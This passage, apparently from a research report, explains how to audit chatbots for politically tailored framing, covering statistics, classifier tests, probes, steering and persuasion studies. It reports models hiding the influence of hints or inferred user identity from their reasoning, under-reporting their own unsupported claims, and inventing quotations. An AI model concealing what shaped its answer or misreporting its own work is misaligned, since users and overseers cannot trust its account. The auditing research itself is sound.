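Once the answers have scores, the auditor has to separate the effect of the user from the variation between repeated answers. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory did this with two answers from each memory setting. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the slants of the two answers with memory, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ those of the two without. The gap between the settings is the average distance over the four possible pairings of an answer with memory and one without. The gap within the settings is the average distance between two answers from the same setting. The noise-adjusted gap is the first minus the second:

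$$G = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}|m_i - o_j| - \frac{1}{2}\big(|m_1 - m_2| + |o_1 - o_2|\big)$$

Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Slants with memory | Slants without memory | Mean gap between settings | Mean gap within settings | $G$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

In the first case, one answer with memory has a slant of 1, but the two answers with memory differ so much that this could easily be chance. In the second, both answers moved together, so the whole gap remains. The negative value in the third case has no meaning by itself. With only two answers per setting, $G$ is very noisy for any one question, but it becomes informative when the auditor averages it over many questions and users. If memory has no effect, that average should be close to zero.

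The result depends on what the auditor subtracts. The diagram in the Princeton group's post describes the calculation above, but the post's summary compares the gap between settings with the gap between two answers without memory. In the first case, the summary's version would give 0.5 instead of 0, because it counts the extra variability with memory as an effect of memory. Either choice is defensible if the auditor states it clearly.

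Even the stricter version can be positive when memory doesn't change the average slant. Suppose answers without memory always score 0, while answers with memory score +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The average slant is 0 in both settings, but $G$ averages 0.5. A positive $G$ therefore shows that memory changes the distribution of slants, but not in which direction.

To test the direction, the auditor gives each user a sign, such as $s = +1$ for a Republican and $s = -1$ for a Democrat when positive slants favour Republicans. The directional shift is

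$$S = s\left(\frac{m_1 + m_2}{2} - \frac{o_1 + o_2}{2}\right)$$

If the slants are (1, 1) and (0, 0), $S$ is +1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat, while $G$ is 1 for both. The auditor doesn't need to subtract the within-setting gap from $S$, because random movements towards and away from the user cancel out over many questions.

An unbalanced sample can distort $S$. Suppose memory moves every answer 0.1 points towards the Democrats, whoever the user is. In a sample of 100 Democrats and 60 Republicans, the average shift towards the user's side would be (100 × 0.1 − 60 × 0.1) / 160, or 0.025, even though the model didn't tailor its answers to the user's party. Averaging within each party and then taking the mean of the two averages gives the correct answer of zero.

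An auditor can adapt both measures to framing. For $G$, the auditor can replace the difference in slant with any distance between two answers, such as the difference in how they divide their words among the relevant considerations. For $S$, the auditor must predict the direction of the change, because frames have no natural left and right. The auditor might predict that the first user's answers will devote more words to order when memory is on, and count any increase as positive for that user.

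### One difference and three frames

A simpler audit is to count which frame leads each answer. Suppose an auditor collects 40 answers to the clinic question for the permit profile and 40 for the shelter profile. Legality leads in 22 answers for the permit profile (55%) and 12 for the shelter profile (30%), a gap of 25 percentage points.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the auditor first assumes that both profiles have the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is 34 out of 80, or 42.5%, so the standard error of the difference is

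$$\sqrt{0.425 \times 0.575 \times \left(\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{40}\right)} \approx 0.11$$

The observed gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the profile made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.02, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

But the auditor also tested hierarchy and empathy, and with three tests, the chance that at least one will pass by luck is higher than 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to about 0.017, and the result for legality no longer passes.

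The failure doesn't show that the profiles get the same framing. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 46 points, so the true difference could be slight or large. With the same percentages and 80 answers per profile, $p$ would be about 0.001 and the result would pass. The threshold of 0.05 would also have been fair if the auditor had named legality as the main outcome and treated the other two frames as exploratory before collecting the data, but not if they chose legality after seeing the counts.

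An audit of six models on ten questions with three frames involves 180 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about nine of them would be significant by chance even if no model tailored its answers to the user. In an audit of that size, it is better to start with one overall test for each model and examine individual questions only afterwards.

### What small effects cost

Real accounts may show much smaller differences than the invented counts. The directional shift in the Princeton audit was 0.10 standard deviations. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size with a threshold of 0.05. The number of independent answers needed in each condition is

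$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the power. Halving the effect would quadruple the number.

Pairing reduces the number of answers an auditor needs. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the variation between questions. If paired answers have a correlation of $r$, the auditor needs $n(1 - r)$ pairs. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 785 pairs, which is half as many answers in total. Without pairing, a comparison of two groups of 50 conversations has good power only for differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Timoneda's analysis is more sensitive because it uses all five user positions together, but audits of that size can still miss effects as small as the one found in real accounts.

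Repeating one question 785 times would not be enough, because the result would apply only to that question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers and noise from the choice of questions. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the first kind. In one example with 164 programming problems, two models that each answer once must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance in an unpaired test. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points. Wang found that varying answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions, but the data came from comparisons of models' abilities, and the balance may differ for political framing.

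For a comparison of two users, let $\sigma_q$ be how much the true effect varies between questions and $\sigma_e$ how much repeated answers vary. With $N$ questions and $K$ answers per user to each, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2 + 2\sigma_e^2 / K}{N}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_q$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_e$ is 1. Asking 20 questions ten times for each user takes 400 answers and gives a standard error of 0.15. Asking 100 questions twice for each user also takes 400 answers but gives a standard error of 0.11. With only 20 questions, even 4,000 answers would reduce it only to 0.12. Asking many questions twice is therefore usually a better use of the money than asking a few questions many times, and two answers are enough to calculate $G$.

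Answers from one conversation or one person also resemble each other, so they are not independent. The analysis should treat each conversation, or each participant in a field audit, as one cluster. When Timoneda made this adjustment, the main results held.

With thousands of answers, a model judge has to do most of the scoring. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) builds on a method that uses a few human ratings to correct the judge. Suppose the judge rates how much the substance differs in 1,000 pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average rating is 0.30. People then rate a random 100 of these pairs. On those 100, the judge's average is 0.34 and the human average is 0.22, so the judge is 0.12 too high. Subtracting this from 0.30 gives a corrected estimate of 0.18. If the judge's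 ratings and the human ones have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one based only on human ratings of 236 pairs.

Emmenegger and colleagues extend the method to audits with many comparisons and few human ratings for each. They use the ratings from the other comparisons to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ones, then correct each comparison with its own ratings, which protects against a judge that errs differently on different models or users. They also prove that using the other comparisons' ratings helps only when the relationship is nonlinear, for example because the judge exaggerates small differences and understates large ones.

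### Guessing the user from the answer

Unlike these tests, a classifier test does not require the auditor to choose a frame or scale in advance. It measures how accurately a program can predict, from an answer alone, which of two user profiles the answer was written for. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The auditor labels each answer with its user's profile, shuffles the answers and splits them into two sets, then trains a classifier on the first set and uses it to predict the labels in the second. If the answers for both profiles have the same distribution and each profile contributes the same number of answers, the classifier should be right about half the time.

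With 200 answers in the second set, random guessing would get 120 or more right only about 0.3% of the time. But a real difference in framing may produce only modest accuracy. In the invented count, where the gap is 25 points, an observer who guessed "permit profile" whenever an answer led with legality and "shelter profile" otherwise would be right 62.5% of the time. An auditor whose classifier is right 55% of the time needs about 620 test answers for 80% power, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, in addition to the answers used for training.

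Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, used the same idea to measure partisanship in the US Congress, defining it as how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party from the words. For a one-minute speech, the chance of guessing correctly was 54% in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009. Most of the recent increase came from the parties using different words for the same topic, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". Differences in voting followed a different path over the same period, so in Congress, as in chatbot answers, differences in stance are a poor guide to differences in wording.

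They warn mainly about small samples. Because there are so many possible phrases, many will appear for only one profile by accident. If "municipal charter" occurs once in 80 answers, a naive measure will treat it as a sign of the profile that received it. In the Congress data, measures that ignored this bias made partisanship look no higher today than in the past. Testing the classifier on answers it has not seen removes most of the problem. The auditor can also shuffle the profile labels at random and repeat the whole procedure. If the classifier still beats chance, the method is flawed.

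A harder problem is that the classifier will use any difference between answers. If one user writes "undocumented" and the answer repeats the word, the classifier can identify the user even if every user's answer raises the same considerations. A phrase such as "since you volunteer at a shelter" makes the user even easier to identify. Length, greetings and reading level can also reveal the user. High accuracy therefore shows that answers depend on the user, but not that their framing does.

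To narrow this down, the auditor can remove personal details and any wording copied from the user, or give the classifier only the frame codes. The auditor can also train a second classifier on the suspected confounds alone and compare its accuracy with the first's. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a classifier given only the users' side of conversations from three public collections could identify the collection 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The first message alone gave 68.8%, while the number of turns and words gave only 38.8%, so the clues were mostly in what people wrote. An auditor who took left-wing users from one collection and right-wing users from another could therefore get high accuracy from differences between the collections.

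When answers come from real accounts, all the answers given to one person should go into the same set. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to recognise a particular person's job or home town and then appear to recognise their politics.

### Watching a model over time

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that one-off audits are not enough, because models change often, their answers differ between people, and researchers usually cannot recover past answers. Studying how chatbots affected last year's voters, for example, would require answers that a researcher had saved at the time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) provides one such archive, with daily answers from 12 models to a fixed set of election questions over four months. Some versions of the questions mention the user's demographics or politics.

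Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose an alarm for ideological changes in a model. It needs no access to the inside of the model and works as follows:

1. Ask the model a set of open questions on a topic several times each, and save the answers.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and average the embeddings for each period.
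4. Measure the similarity of the two averages.
5. For each question, pool the old and new answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the similarity. Repeat this many times.

The alarm goes off if the real similarity is lower than in at least 95% of the random splits. Shuffling within each question keeps the same questions in the old and new groups.

To test the method, Kröger and Barkett simulated a company that secretly changes its system prompt. Some of the altered prompts made the model a religious believer. Others made it believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this, and the test questions for these covered only general politics. A final test used Grok 4's real system prompt and a version with a conservative Christian slant. Across all the tests, the method missed 10 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 cases without a change. All 37 detections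 in the Grok test involved the same altered prompt, so that result is evidence about only one change.

The method's high sensitivity is also its main weakness. Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger a detection. An embedding also mixes content with style, so a low similarity can reflect different wording or different substance. Emmenegger and colleagues make the same criticism of comparisons between users. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tested an unchanged model every week at a significance threshold of 0.05 would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

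To detect tailoring, an auditor would compare two users instead of two periods and ask their questions at the same time. If the users are a counterfactual pair, shuffling answers within each question still works. However, almost any change to the profile would probably be detected, even an irrelevant one. The auditor should therefore test whether the shelter and permit profiles differ more from each other than two profiles with unrelated hobbies do. Using frame codes instead of embeddings would also show what had changed.

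With real users, the auditor needs several people on each side and has to shuffle people between the groups, keeping each person's answers together. Any two people differ in many ways, so a test that shuffled individual answers would nearly always find a difference, whatever their politics. Shuffling people limits what a small study can show. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible $p$ is 0.1, however many answers each person provides. With five on each side there are 126 ways, and $p$ can fall below 0.01.

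Monitoring should also cover several kinds of users. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. The average position hardly changed, so monitoring with only one neutral account could easily have missed the change.

### Where to run the audit

Auditors can use invented users, scripted accounts, real people's accounts or donated chat logs. The choice involves a trade-off between realism and control:

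| Type of audit | Realism | Control | Privacy | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented users on a bare model | Low, with no product memory | High, as one cue can change at a time | No real person involved | Easy through an API |
| Scripted accounts in the product | Medium, with real memory but an artificial history | Medium, as the company decides what to store | No real person involved | Slow, and companies may block automated accounts |
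| Field audit | High, apart from the set questions | Memory can be switched on and off, but histories are fixed | Answers may reveal personal details | Needs willing participants |
| Donated chat logs | Highest, with people's own questions | None over who asked what | Very sensitive | Depends on users exporting their data |

Testing with invented users is the best way to show that a particular cue causes a difference, but the result may not carry over to a product. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users enter the same prompts in their own accounts, and compared the answers with those the underlying models gave through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but 35% of answers in real accounts. Not all of this gap is due to personalisation, since the product and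 the API also differ in other ways. An auditor would need repeated answers from each account to separate personalisation from those other differences.

Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of invented user. Two used chat histories from a public collection, picked either at random or for relevance to the question, and produced less varied answers than real accounts did. The third used short written profiles, which tended to produce more varied answers than real accounts. This suggests that an audit based on profiles could exaggerate how much answers differ between real people, though the questions were mostly about things like films and restaurants.

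**Scripted accounts** let an auditor test the actual product. With only one account per persona, as in the experiment by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, the auditor can't tell a peculiarity of the account from an effect of the persona. Using several accounts per persona, including exact duplicates, would solve this but take much more work. Research assistants had to copy the messages by hand for the 28 conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran on the ChatGPT website.

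Language models can take over some of this work. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has a model operate each account in the role of a person with a given age, gender, race, education and city, and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. However, the model may play a caricature and give the product stronger signals than any real user would. A scripted history may also be too thin to trigger personalisation. Hannák and colleagues found clear personalisation for real users of Google, but in accounts they created themselves, only logging in and location had a measurable effect. A null result from new accounts therefore doesn't rule out personalisation for real users.

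**Field audits** avoid this problem because the histories are real. Switching memory on and off within one account is also good evidence that memory causes the difference, but it can't show which memory was responsible. Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, religion and where they live, and a model may respond to any of these. The number of questions is limited too. Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer surveys. Letting participants hide parts of an answer, as the Princeton audit did, protects their privacy, but researchers may lose some of the clearest examples of tailoring if participants hide the most personal passages.

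**Donated chat logs** record what people ask when no researcher is involved. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users obtained their histories under the GDPR, the European Union data protection law that gives people a right to the data a company holds on them. The files contain every message, its time and the model that answered, and can include the user's name, email address and phone number. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also relied on this right. The raw data for *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* were 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, and an automated process replaced names and places with generic labels.

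Logs alone can hardly prove that a model tailors its answers, because two users almost never ask the same question, and the logs don't show how the model would have answered a different user. Surveys of the users may also omit the key variable, as in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which recorded age, gender and country but not politics. Removing names and places from the logs protects the people who donated them, but it can also delete the cue that affected an answer.

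The logs are more useful for designing experiments. With the donors' consent, an auditor could take a real history, change one politically revealing detail and send both versions to the model with the clinic question. This would combine a realistic history with the control of a counterfactual pair, though it would still not reproduce how the product chooses memories. Wang and colleagues ask companies to provide realistic user profiles, either anonymised or synthetic, and to explain how their products personalise answers. With these, outside auditors could build much more realistic tests without collecting anyone's private conversations.

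## Can tailoring be detected from inside the model or by one user?

Detecting a small difference in framing can take hundreds of answers. If a model infers things about the user before it answers, it might be easier to look for those inferences in its internal calculations. Researchers can try this with open models. Someone using ChatGPT can't, but they can ask the model what it has inferred about them, or repeat a question under different conditions and compare the answers.

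### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the user from these numbers. To build one for conservatism, researchers would run conversations by people of known politics through the model and record the activations $h$ at the end of each. They would then find the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict which users are conservative:

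$$P(\text{conservative}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

This trains only the probe, not the model. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information correlated with the user's politics.

Researchers can also use the weights to alter the picture. In steering, they add a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes its answer, so that $h$ becomes $h + Nw$. A larger $N$ pushes harder towards "conservative".

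Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated both uses in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Their prototype, TalkTuner, used probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to estimate and display the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could watch the estimates during a chat and fix an attribute at a different value to see how the answers changed. The dashboard did not cover politics.

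The probes were 94% to 98% accurate when the researchers applied them after a prompt about the user, but it is unclear what they had detected. In slides for a talk, Viegas (2024), one of TalkTuner's creators, asked whether it was "a world model or a word model". If someone writes that they own a Rolls-Royce, the probe classifies them as wealthy, but it may be reacting only to the name of the car. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with a classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the users' messages, without any language model. It predicted the same four attributes with 91% to 98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of clues to that attribute. Llama may still have represented its users' attributes internally, but the probes' accuracy can't show that it did.

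### From stereotypes to real conversations

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, controlled the clues much more carefully. They trained probes on short introductions in which users either stated their age, gender, race or social class or gave no information. They then tested conversations in which users stated none of these but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

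These probes were not trained on the foods or hobbies, so the association must come from the model. It could still be an association with miso soup rather than with the person who eats it. Even when users had stated their gender at the start, stereotypes led the probe for Llama to predict the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B named the right party for 64.4% of the tweets. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe would rank them correctly about 94.5% of the time. These figures measure different things, and many of the tweets aren't political, but the model evidently holds more partisan information than its answers show. However, the probe identifies the party of a tweet's author, and politicians' tweets are much more partisan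 than most people's questions to a chatbot.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes, including political orientation, and the researchers treated the answers as the model's "beliefs". They then compressed the model's activations from each conversation into 128 numbers and gave these to a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first. Researchers can read the model's beliefs about the user from the compressed version and overwrite them.

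Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on explicit statements about the user. These scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. A probe that works on "I am a conservative" may therefore fail with a user whose politics come out gradually. The researchers' own method scored 0.66 to 0.68 on real conversations, but it predicted the model's guesses about users rather than their actual traits. The multiple-choice questions also forced the model to guess, so it might not have formed some of these "beliefs" unprompted.

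Users' actual traits are harder to predict. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on stereotypes, trained probes on real conversations from users who had described themselves. The best scores were about 0.4 for classification among all groups and 0.7 for classification between two groups of equal size.

### What each experiment can establish

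A model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answer. The information can also affect the answer without changing its ideology, for example by making the language simpler. Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Intervention |
| --- | --- |
| The model represents the user's politics. | Change the user's politics in the conversation without giving them away in the wording, and check whether the probe's reading follows. |
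| The representation affects the answer. | Overwrite the representation, keep the conversation and question the same, and compare the result with a random change of equal size. |
| The effect is ideological. | Overwrite it while the model argues a fixed side, and have a blinded judge score the framing. Repeat with an unrelated attribute as a control. |

The experiment by Holmov and colleagues comes closest to the second test. In Llama 3.1 8B, overwriting a user attribute changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, while a random change of the same size affected 13%. Overwriting also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so researchers who made a user seem more conservative this way might also change the user's apparent income or mood. These results cover only the model's answers about the user. In a separate test, making the user's intent seem benign cut the model's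 refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, a much larger effect than random changes had. A representation of the user can therefore affect other behaviour, but that test changed the user's apparent intent, not their politics.

Tam provides the clearest examples of an ideological effect. She pushed the model's activations in a Democratic or Republican direction while it completed 150 prompts. After "Repealing Obamacare would", both versions opposed repeal, but the Democratic version quoted a Democratic senator who called it reckless, and the Republican one cited the opposition of three medical associations. The steering changed the framing but not the stance, as in the clinic case. A question about the American Dream led to a book about racism in one direction and a conservative podcast in the other, while advice on buying a car stayed much the same. Many of the quotations the steered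 model attributed to real people appear to be invented.

But Tam's direction came from politicians' own words, so steering may have made the model write as a Republican would, rather than tailor its answer to a Republican reader. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered a Llama model's own political answers left or right, in English and four other languages, without using any representation of a user. A model's ideology can therefore be adjustable even if the model never adjusts it to the person asking. None of these experiments traces a cue from the user through an internal representation to the framing of a political answer.

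An auditor can show an ideological effect without looking inside the model. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on news events related to 450 policy dilemmas. They kept each event the same and added a political profile of the user, an opinion from the user, both or neither. Three model judges placed the answers on a left–right scale and flagged loaded framing and the omission of one side's arguments. Since only the information about the user changed, a consistent difference in the scores is an ideological effect of that information. The experiment can't identify the internal mechanism, but an auditor may not need it.

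Activation readings may add little to such experiments. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran the edited prompts and collected 30 responses to each. The study did not focus on political tailoring and excluded steering, so it doesn't rule out a useful role for model internals. It does suggest that a probe's reading still needs to be tested by experiment.

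### Asking the model what it has inferred

Asking the model directly is an unreliable way for an ordinary user to detect tailoring. In the experiment on stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked questions such as "What is my race?" The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers, even where the probes showed a large change. But after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama answered a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" with one that featured Korean street food and K-pop. Neplenbroek and colleagues also cite Kantharuban and colleagues, who found that models' answers do not disclose this kind of personalisation when users ask about it.

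Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested self-report on a larger scale, though not on politics. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically a job and one or two hobbies. The models then completed six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing their home. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 143,616 claims about the users in these answers and classified 35% to 49% of each model's claims as stereotypes or inventions. Some invention was unavoidable, because three facts aren't enough to describe someone's home. The rate was 57.8% for describing the home and 27.0% for choosing the gift.

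When the researchers directly asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and give evidence, only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were incorrect. A careful reply to "What do you know about me?" is therefore weak evidence of what a model will assume when it writes for that user.

Each model also audited its own answers. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge classified 48.7% as unsupported, the highest share. For Kimi-K2.5, the model's figure was 58.2% and the judge's was 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the models' figures and the judge's was −0.60, so models that classified the fewest of their claims as unsupported tended to have the most by the judge's count. This result is tentative because the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The audits were more useful for separating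 a single model's worse answers from its better ones, with scores of 0.58 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. An audit may help a user identify a model's less reliable answers, but not choose between models.

A perfect audit of this kind would still miss much of the tailoring in the clinic case. The answer about untreated illness makes no claims about the shelter volunteer, so the audit would flag nothing, even if her volunteering had determined what the answer emphasised.

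Training may make models' self-reports more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to kinds of prompts not in the training data. But a user cannot tell whether a commercial chatbot has had such training, and running the edited prompt is still more reliable than asking the model what the edit would change.

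### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user who can see it might look there for signs of tailoring. To test whether this works, researchers add a cue to a question, select the cases where the answer changes to match the cue, and read the reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) used as one cue a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The researchers counted the cue's influence as disclosed only if the reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer, not if it just mentioned the professor. By the same standard, reasoning that notes "the user volunteers at a shelter" doesn't show that this fact shaped the answer.

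*Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint can shift the distribution of answers even if the reasoning never mentions it, so the lack of a mention doesn't show that the hint had no effect. The paper locates where the hint takes effect by restarting the model from different points in the reasoning and comparing the answers that follow.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in its reasoning in 95.5% of cases, but in its final answer in 72.5%. It was one of the two most consistent models. Comparing explanations doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

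Most of this research used hints about the correct answer, which are easier to acknowledge than a vague impression of a user's politics. The closest evidence on user cues is a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues. Holmov and colleagues cite it as finding that leading models change their behaviour according to the identity they infer but rarely mention doing so.

### What one user can learn from a few trials

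The most direct check is to compare answers with memory on and off. The user asks the same question several times in each setting, starting a new conversation each time, and notes which consideration comes first in each answer.

A single comparison is close to useless. Suppose that, for the user who writes about permits, 55% of answers lead with legality when memory is on and 30% do when it is off. If he asks once in each setting, there is a 48% chance that both answers or neither will lead with legality, and a 13.5% chance that only the answer with memory off will, which is the reverse of the true difference.

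Five answers in each setting are better but still not many. If memory had no effect and legality led half of all answers, the two counts would differ by three or more (four against one, for example) about 11% of the time. With the real difference in this example, they would differ by that much about 21% of the time. So even a gap this large is only about twice as likely when memory matters as when it doesn't.

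Even a difference that holds up over many trials may not come from the user's politics. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues placed a real conversation before unrelated yes-or-no questions on subjects such as politics and benefits. The choice of conversation changed a model's share of "yes" answers by up to 50 percentage points. Yet the average difference between demographic groups was never more than five points, and it was among the smallest for groups with different political leanings. The conversation's topic predicted the answers much better than the person's traits did. Political answers were more liberal after conversations about racism or the plot of *The Handmaid's Tale*, and more conservative after conversations about immigration policy or pets.

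Someone who had recently asked about their dog might therefore get a different political answer for reasons that have little to do with who they are. The effect could be weaker in a commercial product, since the researchers put a whole conversation directly before the question and memory often supplies only short notes. A user who gets different answers with memory on and off can conclude that something in their history affects the answer, but not that the model has identified their politics. Getting the same answer doesn't rule out tailoring either, because the product may still use their name or location with memory off.

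**Rewording the question** tests how the model responds to the user's language, not to its picture of the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that swapping contested terms can reverse a model's stance. But harmless changes can also have surprising effects. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", it stayed a comedy. A user who replaces "undocumented" with "illegal" should therefore also try two or three neutral rewordings. If the answers to those differ just as much, the political term probably isn't the cause.

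**Asking as someone with opposite views** shows whether the model can tailor its answer, but the result depends on how the user signals those views. Fu and colleagues found that the models most sensitive to a user's stated opinion were not necessarily the most sensitive to a political identity. When a user gave both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Stating an identity ("I'm a conservative") is therefore a separate test from stating an opinion ("I think the clinics should be closed").

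The choice of cue can matter more than the group it stands for. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that answers to different groups signalled by the same type of cue were more alike than answers to one group signalled by different types of cue. If the shelter volunteer compares the answer from her own account with the answer to a prompt that begins "As a strict conservative", she changes both the politics and the type of cue. She would do better to turn memory off and compare two invented users who introduce themselves in the same way, one as a shelter volunteer and the other as someone who prepares permit applications. This still wouldn't show what the model does with her real history, but it could reveal legal arguments that her original answer left out.

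## Does tailored framing change beliefs, and what limits it?

Changes that memory makes to a user's answers matter mainly if they affect what people believe. Tailored answers could do three kinds of harm. They could persuade someone to adopt a position that the model is biased towards or that whoever instructed it favours, or they could reinforce what someone already thinks. They could also leave people without a shared account of an issue, so that one voter sees the clinics as a matter of order, another sees untreated illness, and neither understands what the other is talking about, even if both vote to open the clinics. Evidence of one harm isn't evidence of the others, because an answer that mirrors a user's views has little to persuade them of.

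### Persuasion

Chatbots can change political opinions. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. It's less clear whether information about the user makes a chatbot more persuasive.

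The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a social or political question with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, such as age and party, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. This figure combines the effect of the personal data with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

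The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.07).

Two other experiments found little or no gain from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used messages written by GPT-4 on four political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults and 707 issues.

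| Experiment | Format | What the model knew | Effect of tailoring, compared with AI without the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues | A ten-minute debate | Six personal attributes | +48.7% in the odds of greater agreement (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One 200-word message | One to nine personal attributes | −1.4 percentage points, not significant |
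| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation of about seven turns | The person's initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine personal details | +0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) |

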